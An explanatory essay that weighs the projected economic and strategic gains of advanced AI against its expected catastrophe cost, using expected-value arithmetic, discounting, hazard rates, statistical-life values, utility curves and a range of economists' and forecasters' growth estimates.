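# Comparing the Economic Prize of Advanced AI with Its Expected Catastrophe Cost

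## What is being compared, and in what units

Advanced AI may make countries much richer, and it may also cause a disaster that kills a large part of humanity. Economists, forecasters and strategists have tried to quantify both possibilities and compare them. The prize is what people gain if advanced AI arrives without a catastrophe: higher output, better health and, for a state, strategic advantage. The expected catastrophe cost is the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe multiplied by the loss if it happens. Most of this work is about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of comparable scale, though some forecasters ask about smaller disasters.

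Published estimates of AI's economic benefits and its catastrophe risk are in different units. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 study led by Ezra Karger, economists forecast American growth if AI progress is extremely rapid up to 2030. They expected the economy to be growing at 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025, according to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median member of a separate panel of AI experts saw a 5% chance that, if progress is rapid, AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050.

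A government cannot tell from these two figures alone which matters more. It also needs to estimate how long the extra growth lasts, how much good the extra income does, and the value of what would be lost in order to turn the 5% into an expected cost. Both figures are also conditional on rapid progress, and the economists gave their version of that scenario only a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the growth study.

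Measuring both the prize and the catastrophe in GDP leaves out most of what people would mind about extinction, because GDP counts only the lost output. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, an article by Wynne and Derr from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, plots a modest AI boost, a benign "singularity" of runaway machine progress and human extinction on one chart of American GDP per head. It finds little evidence for putting much weight on either extreme.

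### The basic sum

For a one-time choice between developing advanced AI and forgoing it, the expected value of going ahead is

expected value = (1 − p) × prize − p × loss

where p is the probability of catastrophe, and the prize and the loss are both differences from a world without advanced AI.

As an invented example, suppose the prize is worth ten years of a country's present income and a catastrophe would destroy a hundred years' worth. If the probability of catastrophe, p, is 5%, the expected gain is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 years of income. If p is 10%, the expected loss is one year (0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 100 = −1). The two choices are equally good at the break-even risk, which is prize ÷ (prize + loss), here 10/110 or about 9%.

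If p stays at 5% but the loss is 400 years of income instead of 100, the sum falls to 9.5 − 20 = −10.5, and the break-even risk drops to about 2.4%. So two officials who agree about the probability can reach opposite conclusions because they value the loss differently. Multiplying the prize and the loss by the same factor doesn't change the break-even risk, which depends only on their ratio.

### Three questions that often run together

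Whether to take the gamble depends on the sign of that sum. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, posed the problem this way for AI. He asked when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, given that AI brings both fast growth and a risk of extinction.

How much to spend on making AI safer is a different matter. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, took it as given that companies will develop AI and asked how much of GDP should go to reducing the danger. (Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, an AI company. He wrote both papers before the move, according to Platypus Economics, the newsletter of the economist Justin Wolfers.)

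A bigger prize makes the gamble easier to accept and also makes safety spending more worthwhile. In the basic sum, cutting p by one percentage point is worth 1% of the prize and loss combined, because avoiding a catastrophe also saves the prize. With a loss of 100 years of income, that is 1.1 years for a prize of 10 and 1.5 years for a prize of 50. Believing that AI is worth the risk is therefore no reason to want less spent on reducing that risk.

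Another question is which side grows faster as AI becomes more capable. We can't answer it with a sum worked out for today's systems, because it depends on how both sides change. If a stronger system doubled the prize in the first example from 10 to 20 but raised p from 5% to 20%, the sum would fall from +4.5 to 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4. If p only doubled, the sum would stay positive. Jones expects the two sides to rise together to some extent, since the world in which AI transforms living standards is also the one in which it seems most likely to be dangerous, but this doesn't establish which side rises faster.

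### Compounding and discounting

A growth rate is a speed, and it becomes a prize only after it has run for some time. American GDP per head has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1870, by Wynne and Derr's figures. At that rate income roughly doubles in 40 years, which is also what Stanford GSB gives for the past 40. At 10% a year for 40 years it multiplies by about 45. (Jones gets 55 from the same inputs because he lets growth compound continuously instead of once a year.)

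Small differences in growth compound too, though less dramatically. An extra 0.3 percentage points a year, which Wynne and Derr treat as a reasonable guess for AI's effect over a decade, leaves income about 3% higher after ten years. The gap between the 2.4% and 3.5% growth rates above, if it lasted 25 years, would leave income about 30% higher. This is partly why estimates of the prize differ so widely. The scenarios of Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), economists writing for the Anthropic Institute, run from less than half a point of extra growth by 2030 to growth of 15% a year, which doubles an economy in five years.

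Gains that arrive later usually count for less. Economists reduce the value of future gains and losses by a percentage for each year of delay, called the discount rate, and call the reduced total the present value. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a benefit 40 years away counts for about 67% of the same benefit now, and at 5% it counts for 14%. A benefit of one unit a year that goes on forever has a present value of one divided by the discount rate, which is 100 units at 1% and 50 at 2%.

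How much the discount rate matters depends on when the gains and the danger arrive. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, it doesn't affect the comparison, because all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. The higher income and the lost lives then extend over the same infinite future, so discounting reduces both by the same proportion. If the danger comes in the next ten years and the gains build up over forty, a high discount rate reduces the prize much more than the loss.

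### Hazard rates and cumulative probability

A "1%" risk can be a chance per month, per year or over a longer period. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) defines the hazard rate as the chance per month that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened already. Other economists use a yearly rate. A cumulative probability is the chance that the catastrophe happens at any time within a stated period. It equals one minus the chance of surviving every year of that period. At a constant hazard of 1% a year for 40 years, the chance of survival is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 33%. Adding the forty 1% risks would give 40%, which is too high because it counts each later year's risk in full even though the catastrophe may already have happened.

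| A risk of 1% ... | within 1 year | within 10 years | within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| in total, at some point in the next decade | at most 1% | 1% | 1% |
| per year | 1% | 10% | 33% |
| per month | 11% | 70% | 99% |

All three versions are in use. Jones's 2025 paper uses a baseline one-time risk of 1% over roughly the next decade. His 2023 paper uses 1% a year, a value he says he made up for illustration. Gan studies a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each leading AI company may create at, for example, 1% a month. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 5% chance by 2050, which is about 0.2% a year if the risk is spread evenly. That is a fifth of Jones's illustrative figure, but it refers to a less severe disaster.

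Gan separates two hazards. One comes from having a model of a given strength in the world and accrues each month. The other comes from moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and accrues with each step in capability. In Gan's model, slower development spreads the same steps over more months. Unless people use those months to learn how to make the systems safer, the slowdown increases the total hazard that accrues over time without reducing the hazard from the steps.

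### Pricing small risks of death

Governments compare lives with income using the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total amount people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death that add up to one expected death prevented. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. This is different from what one person would pay to avoid certain death, since most people could not pay $10 million.

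In Platypus Economics in September 2026, Wolfers used airbags to illustrate how officials apply the value of a statistical life (VSL). Airbags cost American car buyers about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or about $1.2 million per life saved. At a VSL of $10 million, those lives are worth $50 billion, far more than the airbags cost. The example compares a car with an airbag to the same car without one, so it can show whether the safety spending is worthwhile but not whether to have cars at all.

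Most research on AI risk still uses $10 million as the value of a statistical life, which is now on the low side and makes the estimates of the loss somewhat conservative. The U.S. Department of Transportation's current figure is $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets out the method.

Even the lower figure produces large sums when applied to AI. Jones multiplies $10 million by a 1% risk of death and gets $100,000 per person, more than the average American GDP per head of about $85,000. The $100,000 is a one-time amount that covers all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more, while GDP is a yearly flow, so the comparison does not mean that people should give up a whole year's income every year. If the risk arises once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones estimates that the payment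 spreads out to roughly 5–10% of income a year, before allowing for how well the spending works.

The same stakes are far larger than the amount investors have put into AI companies. Answering readers in a later issue of Platypus Economics, Wolfers compared the trillions of dollars invested with costs and benefits that he would count in quadrillions or quintillions. He did not show the calculation. Valuing about 340 million Americans at $10 million each gives $3.4 quadrillion, but reaching quintillions would require further assumptions, for example about future generations.

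Jones also converts the VSL into a value per year of life. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, a VSL of $10 million comes to $250,000 per year. The 2023 paper compares this with consumption of about $40,000 per person and concludes that a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. The 2025 paper puts consumption at $56,000, which would lower the ratio to 4.5 with the same VSL. But the $56,000 is for 2023, when the Department of Transportation's VSL was $13.2 million, and using that VSL brings the ratio back to about six.

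### What extra income is worth

A person who is 45 times richer is not 45 times better off, and nearly everything in the comparison depends on how far short of that they fall. Economists describe this with a utility curve, which turns consumption into wellbeing. The standard one is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's, and γ is risk aversion, which measures how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people grow richer. Death has a utility of zero. The constant ū makes life at today's average income worth more than death, and Jones sets it so that a year of such a life has a value of six, the ratio above.

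With γ = 1, or log utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. With γ = 2, the formula becomes 7 − 1/c, so each doubling adds half as much as the one before and wellbeing always stays below 7. Utility is bounded in this way in the standard formula whenever γ is above 1.

| Income, relative to today | Wellbeing, log utility | Wellbeing, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
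| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 6.75 |
| 45 | 9.8 | 6.98 |
| without limit | without limit | approaches 7 |

The two curves hardly differ for a doubling of income. They part company over the kind of growth that people hope for from advanced AI. Wolfers's own example is a world with 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe for 40 years, which means a 45-fold rise in income with a chance of about 67%, and the end of humanity with a chance of about 33%. In the basic sum, the loss is 6 under either curve, since death takes wellbeing from 6 to zero. Under log utility the prize is 3.8, and the sum is 0.67 × 3.8 − 0.33 × 6, or about +0.6. The gamble is worth taking. With γ = 2 the prize is just under 1, and the sum is about −1.3. (This is a simplification: it looks only at where people end up, and it assumes that without AI their income would stand still.)

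Those two answers assume the same technology, growth rate and danger, and differ only in the utility curve. Under bounded utility, even limitless wealth could add only one unit to the six that people already have, so a large risk of losing the six is a bad trade whatever the growth rate. Wolfers compares this to pizza, where the first slice keeps a person alive and the fifth does very little. Economists routinely use both curves for ordinary changes in income, where the choice between them matters much less. No society has lived at 45 times the present American income, so economists who apply either curve to a prize of that size are extrapolating far beyond anything they have measured.

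## Projections of AI-driven economic growth

Forecasts of how much AI will add to growth differ by a factor of more than a hundred. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, Harford (2025) compares several. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year over the next few years. ARK Invest, an investment manager, thinks the economy could plausibly grow at 7% a year. Epoch AI, a research group, has suggested growth of more than 20% a year once certain conditions hold.

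Economists project AI-driven growth in three main ways. Some add up the savings on tasks that AI can do now or will soon be able to do. Others model how the tasks that machines perform poorly limit the output of everything else. The highest projections come from assuming that machines could do all the work, including the research that leads to better machines.

### Adding up savings on tasks

Economists often measure the gain from a technology as a rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the rise with a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting. As long as AI works by making existing tasks cheaper,

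gain in TFP ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu explained his two inputs in Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024). He estimates that AI can meaningfully affect only about 4.6% of tasks in the American economy within a decade. He bases the saving on existing estimates of what businesses gain from generative AI tools. These estimates average about 14%.

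If an economy spends $100 on production and $4.60 of that goes to tasks that AI can affect, a 14% saving on those tasks frees 64 cents. The economy could then produce the same output with 0.64% less labour and capital. Acemoglu's figure is 0.66%, presumably because he multiplied unrounded inputs. Spread over ten years, that is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, and he regards it as an upper estimate.

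Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI* mentions an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will affect almost 40% of jobs. That is much higher than Acemoglu's 4.6%, but the two figures measure different things. AI can affect a job by changing a small part of it, while Acemoglu leaves out tasks where he thinks the saving would be small or the AI too unreliable. For example, doctors could use AI for diagnosis, but he thinks they would need much more dependable models first.

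His estimate is therefore a judgement about particular systems, which are now old. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, point out that the low growth estimates are based only on recent models such as GPT-4 (2023) and leave out future ones. On a scale of general cognitive ability that they cite, GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%. We can't infer from a higher score how many more tasks firms will hand over, but it makes 4.6% hard to treat as fixed for the next decade.

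Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made a similar calculation with different assumptions about adoption and about how many tasks firms could profitably automate. They got 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, according to the literature review in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Even the bottom of that range is more than seven times Acemoglu's figure, and modest assumptions would be enough to reach it, such as a 25% saving on a fifth of all tasks. Goldman Sachs projects a 7% rise in world GDP over ten years, according to Walsh.

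Another objection is that the calculation omits some of AI's effects on productivity. Acemoglu himself divides the possible effects into four channels, and *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of his paper, starts from that division. The channels include automating tasks such as simple writing and translation, and complementing the tasks that people still do. Faster research could matter more than either. Aghion and Bunel expect the gains from cheaper tasks to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

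The formula is also an approximation that works only for small changes. If AI halved the cost of every task in the economy, the same resources would produce twice as much, a gain of 100%, but the formula gives 50%. It is therefore reasonable for estimating how chatbots will affect productivity over ten years, but of little use for a technology that replaces most human work, because its result stays below 100% whatever the inputs.

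### Weak links

In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) uses the example of computers to explain why very fast progress in one part of the economy may do little for the whole. A modern desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert matrices quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, a kind of task that economists call a weak link.

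Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn the idea into a growth model. Output Y depends on the amounts Y₁, Y₂ and so on of many different tasks:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one task leaves output finite. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3.

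Suppose that machines become infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so with σ at 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1%. Work that people could do remotely on a computer accounts for perhaps a third of GDP. Perfect automation of all of it would raise output by about 19%, once. (Jones and Tonetti give 18%.)

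That 19% depends heavily on σ. With σ at 0.5 the gain is 50%, and with σ at 0.75 output more than triples. The calculation also assumes that workers displaced by machines stay idle. If they moved into the remaining tasks, output would rise further. So the 19% is useful as an illustration that infinite productivity in some tasks need not mean infinite output, but it is not a forecast.

Before making their forecast, Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks in American private business had stayed as it was in 1950, total factor productivity (TFP) growth from then to 2023 would have been 87% lower. Machines improve at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do at theirs. Growth therefore comes mostly from moving tasks from people to machines, and less from improving machines at tasks they already do.

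The weakest part of this evidence is the record of which tasks firms automated when. Jones and Tonetti got this record by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call the measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half the rate they got from ChatGPT, the 3.6-point gap between machines and people in private business could be as small as 0.1 points.

They then run the model forward, with better ideas speeding up automation and automation speeding up the search for ideas. If machines keep improving at the rate seen across private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is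 impossible, so this result means the feedback in the model has grown too strong for anything in the model to limit it.

The difference depends on one number, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. A 1% rise in total output pays for more research and automation, which eventually raise income per person by Φ percent. When Φ is above 1, each round of growth sets off a larger one. Φ is 2.06 in the computer version and 0.95 in the more cautious private-business version. Because 0.95 is so close to 1, a small change in the inputs could move the private-business version into explosive growth, although the takeoff would still be slow.

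Long-run growth depends heavily on whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks. If they can never do 5% of tasks, infinite productivity in the other 95% multiplies output by about 3.6. Growth then falls back to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. With the private-business inputs, the two paths look the same for about 75 years, so we can't tell from current growth figures which one we are on.

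Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) concludes from Jones's article that even rapidly improving AI will probably add only modestly to growth for the next decade or two. In the working-paper version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) adds that weak links may bring the dangers forward even as they delay the benefits, because damage to a single link can be very costly.

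### Machines that do everything

Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, attributes the long-run acceleration of world output to a feedback loop. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke around 1880, when greater wealth stopped leading to more children. AI could restore it and make growth much faster, since a richer economy can build more AI workers even if its population doesn't grow.

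Full automation would make growth take off only if machines also kept getting more productive. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the economy invests 20% of its output, capital wears out at 5% a year, and the capital stock is initially worth 2.5 years of output. If capital did all the work and that ratio stayed the same, the capital stock and output would both grow at 0.20/2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year. With the same investment, growth would be 11% if machines became twice as productive and 27% if they became four times as productive.

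Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), two Epoch AI researchers, examine whether AI could make growth about ten times faster. They find three main reasons to think it might: an AI workforce that expands with the economy, the speed at which that workforce could grow, and the jump in output if automation happens over a short period. They weigh these against nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want, and conclude that none decisively rules out such growth. According to the review in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they put the odds of it happening by 2100 at about 50% if someone builds AI that can broadly substitute for human labour.

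Some results suggest that automation well short of complete could still have large effects. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports simulations in which growth exceeds 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks. Growth above 30%, which would double output about every two years and eight months, requires automating 50–70% of tasks. In the weak-link calculation above, infinitely good machines in a third of the economy raised output by 19% in total, while automating a similar share in Epoch's simulations raises it by more than that every year. This is partly because the simulations include the feedback from automation to further growth, while the weak-link calculation holds everything else constant. Epoch's researchers were surprised at how quickly explosive growth appeared. It may be a real effect of AI, or the model may be missing some of the bottlenecks that slow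 real economies.

Growth of this kind would require machines to replace people in nearly every essential task, physical as well as mental. The economy would need enough energy, materials and chips to turn its output into more machines, and research would have to keep producing advances as new ideas became harder to find. Governments would have to allow this growth. The machines would also have to do what people want, so the largest estimates of the economic prize assume that developers have already solved the problem of controlling them, which is behind much of the worry about catastrophe.

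Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks economists and AI optimists disagree largely because they differ in how seriously they take weak links. This seems right about the models, but it doesn't settle what will happen to growth, because nobody yet knows how hard the last tasks will be to automate.

### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours on average. Respondents gave their overall views, using whatever method they preferred. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

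Each respondent forecast American economic growth first on their overall view of the future, then under each of three assumptions about AI in 2030. With slow progress, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all five-day jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. With rapid progress, AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks and cuts years of research to months or days. AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as people are today.

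Economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The table shows the median growth forecasts, in percent a year. The last column shows the medians of respondents' own 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for the rapid case in the late 2040s.

| Group | Overall view, 2025–29 | Rapid AI, 2025–29 | Overall view, 2045–49 | Rapid AI, 2045–49 | Range, rapid AI, 2045–49 |
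|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0–7.0 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 2.3–9.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.0–7.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.5–7.1 |

In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investment commentary, Klement interprets the survey as showing that forecasters expected essentially no acceleration in growth in the slow case, and only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points over the next five years in the moderate case. Klement also suspects that AI experts' higher forecasts partly reflect their own interests.

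These forecasts are cautious but well above Acemoglu's. Economists expect TFP growth of 1.2% a year in the late 2020s and 1.5% in the late 2040s, against about 1% now, though AI may not account for all of the difference. With rapid AI progress, they expect 2.0% and 2.5% in the same periods. Overall growth in the rapid case comes close to the 4.06% average of the post-war boom between 1951 and 1973.

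Economists most often cited slow adoption to explain why very capable AI would add so little. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to show up in productivity. The economists also cited ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. A few of the reasons given for the rapid case concerned social unrest or existential risk. Because some respondents had already taken part of the danger into account, these forecasts are not purely estimates of the prize.

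In the survey, people who assumed the same AI still disagreed about its effect on the economy. Only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts lies between the scenarios, according to the summary quoted by Marginal Revolution. O'Neill and colleagues say that the results differ largely because AI researchers anticipate human-level general AI and most economists do not, but the survey suggests that disbelief in powerful AI does not explain economists' low growth forecasts. However, the rapid scenario specifies only "most" tasks and leaves open how fast firms adopt the technology, so an economist who believes in weak links can accept all of it and still forecast 3.5% growth.

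The sample is a weakness because 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted, about 3%, completed the survey. The researchers reweighted the economists for experience and location, which made little difference, but reweighting can't correct for any views that made people more likely to take part.

Leaders of AI companies expect much more. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, which excerpts an essay by the economists Moll and Imas, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. It also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion of 30% or more. Moll and Imas themselves argue for annual growth of 4–5% over the next 10–15 years, which is above the survey's median forecasts for the late 2020s, even those that assume rapid AI progress.

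The scenarios by Jones, Sacher and colleagues for the Anthropic Institute cover nearly the full range of this disagreement, and the 15% growth in their top scenario matches the top of Amodei's range. Economists in the survey would find that rate very unlikely, since their pooled forecast for the rapid case gives about a 10% chance of growth above 8.4% in the late 2040s.

### From growth rates to a prize

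If the economy grows at 2% a year without advanced AI, annual output after 20 years is 1.49 times today's. If AI raises growth to 4%, it is 2.19 times today's, and at 10% it is 6.73 times. The gain from AI in the twentieth year alone is therefore 0.71 times today's annual output at 4% growth and 5.24 times at 10%.

We calculate the total gain by discounting each year's difference from the 2% path and adding up the results. The table uses discount rates of 3% and 5%, with output measured at the end of each year. The lower rows also include gains after year 20, assuming that growth then returns to 2% but the economy keeps the lead it has built up.

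| Present value of the gain, in years of today's output | 4% growth for 20 years | 10% growth for 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 years, discounted at 3% | 4.1 | 24.7 |
| First 20 years, discounted at 5% | 3.2 | 18.8 |
| All future years, discounted at 3% | 44 | 321 |
| All future years, discounted at 5% | 12 | 86 |

American output is about $29 trillion a year, so the gain over the first 20 years, discounted at 5% a year, is worth roughly $90 trillion in the slower case and $540 trillion in the faster one. Acemoglu's estimate implies a far smaller gain. If productivity rises steadily by a total of 0.66% over ten years and stays that much higher for another ten, the discounted gain is about 0.07 years of output, or $2 trillion, ignoring any extra investment that the higher productivity brings. The faster case, with 10% growth, is worth more than 250 times as much.

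The discount rate makes a moderate difference over 20 years, but over all future years the prize is more than 3.5 times as large at 3% as at 5%. Most of the value comes after year 20, from a lead that people would have to keep indefinitely. Comparing the larger figures with catastrophe therefore assumes both the growth rate and a lasting lead.

Delay also shrinks the prize, and this is how weak links affect it. If the 20 years of 10% growth start in 20 years' time, with 2% growth until then, the 18.8 years of output fall to 10.5. The fall comes from discounting at 5%, which growth in the meantime partly offsets. An economist could therefore agree with Amodei about where AI leads and still put the prize at little more than half his figure.

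Median forecasts, such as the survey's, tend to understate the expected prize. If there is a 90% chance of 2.5% annual growth and a 10% chance of 10%, the median is 2.5%, but average output after 20 years is 2.15 times today's, the same as from steady growth of 3.9%. A small chance of very fast growth can make up a large part of the expected gain in income, but much less of the expected gain in wellbeing if utility is bounded.

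The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar calculation for the whole world in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He imagines AI giving everyone a standard of living that counts as comfortable in a rich country, which he takes to mean raising world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5%, he values the gain at $13,500 trillion (an extra $674 trillion a year divided by 0.05 is $13,480 trillion), or about 178 years of world output at the time.

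Russell's figure, though, is based on the whole increase arriving at once and lasting forever. If the whole increase arrived 20 years from now instead, its present value would fall to about $5,100 trillion, or 67 years of output, roughly in line with the 86 years in the table for 10% growth. The calculation also leaves out the growth that the world would have had without AI, and including it would reduce the gain further. Both figures estimate the value of a standard of living that Russell would like people to have, and neither is a forecast.

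### What GDP leaves out

All these figures measure output, which omits or misrepresents some of the most important effects of AI. If an AI tutor costs $20 a year and does the work of a human tutor who charged $2,000, a family that switches has $1,980 more a year to spend on other things. A family that could never afford a tutor also gains, perhaps more, but its spending rises by only $20. Statisticians' price adjustments capture part of such gains when a familiar product becomes cheaper, but little of the value of a new product that is free from the start. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, notes that the price of an abundant digital good can approach zero even when its benefit is immense.

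GDP can also overstate how much people benefit. It includes investment, so a data centre adds to GDP in the year a company builds it, whether or not it ever improves anyone's life. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that GDP statistics can for this reason overstate AI's immediate contribution while understating its wider effects on productivity. If very fast growth requires investing a much larger share of output, consumption will grow more slowly than GDP for a while. This affects the comparison with catastrophe because the utility curves economists use for it depend on consumption.

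GDP doesn't count leisure. Economists in the survey expect 55% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, 57% if it is moderate and 59.2% if it is slow, down from 62.6% in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. People who can afford to stop working gain free time, but people who lose their jobs and their income may be much worse off, even as output rises.

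Which of these happens depends on who receives the gains. In the rapid case, economists expect the richest tenth of American households to hold 80% of all wealth by 2050, compared with 71% in 2023. The economist Anton Korinek has modelled an economy in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless the government redistributes income. The conversion above would give that economy a very large prize, but the gain in wellbeing would be much smaller if most of the money went to already-rich owners of the machines.

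GDP reflects better health mainly through what people spend on it and the extra work they do. This understates the benefit, because economists who value years of life directly find that they are worth much more. GDP also overstates the benefit of growth that harms the environment, because it doesn't subtract the damage. O'Neill and colleagues argue that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment, because greater efficiency has tended to lead people to produce and consume more.

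## Putting a value on military and strategic advantage

GDP also leaves out most of what a government hopes to gain by leading its rivals in AI. Better weapons, intelligence and cyber defences might help a country win wars, deter them or get its way without fighting. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). AGI means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as the most competent people.

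Hardly anyone has tried to estimate the value of the military and strategic advantage that advanced AI could bring. Economists have estimated AI's effect on growth, though they disagree about it. Strategists mostly describe a military lead in words, and the few who build mathematical models of an AI race use a symbol or an assumed number for the value of winning.

### What strategists claim

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would defeat the deterrents as well, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down every missile. They suggest that the only country with superintelligence, AI vastly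 better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but a government can't use it to decide how much to pay or risk for such a lead.

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, asked what the government would do if an AI company could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. The Washington Times (2025) reported his warning that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon". The million-programmer figure measures capability, and estimating its military value would also require knowing what those programmers could break into and how well the other side could defend itself.

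Leopold Aschenbrenner comes closer to quantifying the advantage. He thinks that if AI begins to improve itself very quickly, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", even against nuclear deterrents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects this and similar claims.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a lead would be worth so much. They think very advanced AI might be enough to defeat a rival that has only today's systems, yet give no decisive advantage over one that is slightly behind. A rival could also catch up by stealing the model. They also discuss the view that military strength will still depend mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones.

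The political scientist James Fearon wrote a sceptical essay for RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Rendall and colleagues summarise him as arguing that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Sceptics also point out that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production before armed forces can use them.

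These doubts compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a lead has a 50% chance of surviving theft, the armed forces have a 50% chance of adopting the technology before the lead disappears, and the other side has a 50% chance of finding no countermeasure. If the three are independent, the lead has only a one-in-eight chance of being decisive.

### Possible yardsticks

Defence budgets show what countries already pay for military strength. The United States spends roughly $900 billion a year, or about 3% of its output. At a 5% discount rate, and ignoring growth, spending 3% of output every year forever has a present value of 0.6 years of output. By comparison, twenty years of 10% growth came to 18.8 years of output at the same discount rate.

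However, a budget measures what a country pays, which may be far less than it would be willing to pay. Defence could be as good a bargain as the airbags in the first section, or a bad one, since governments partly spend to match their rivals or to protect jobs. Likewise, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. That share would be about $116 billion today, but it measures only the bomb's cost, not its value.

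A more direct approach is to estimate the war losses that a lead would avoid. If a lead cut the yearly chance of a great-power war from 1% to 0.5%, and the war would destroy two years of output, the lead would save 1% of output a year on average. This approach usefully measures the lead in the same units as the economic prize.

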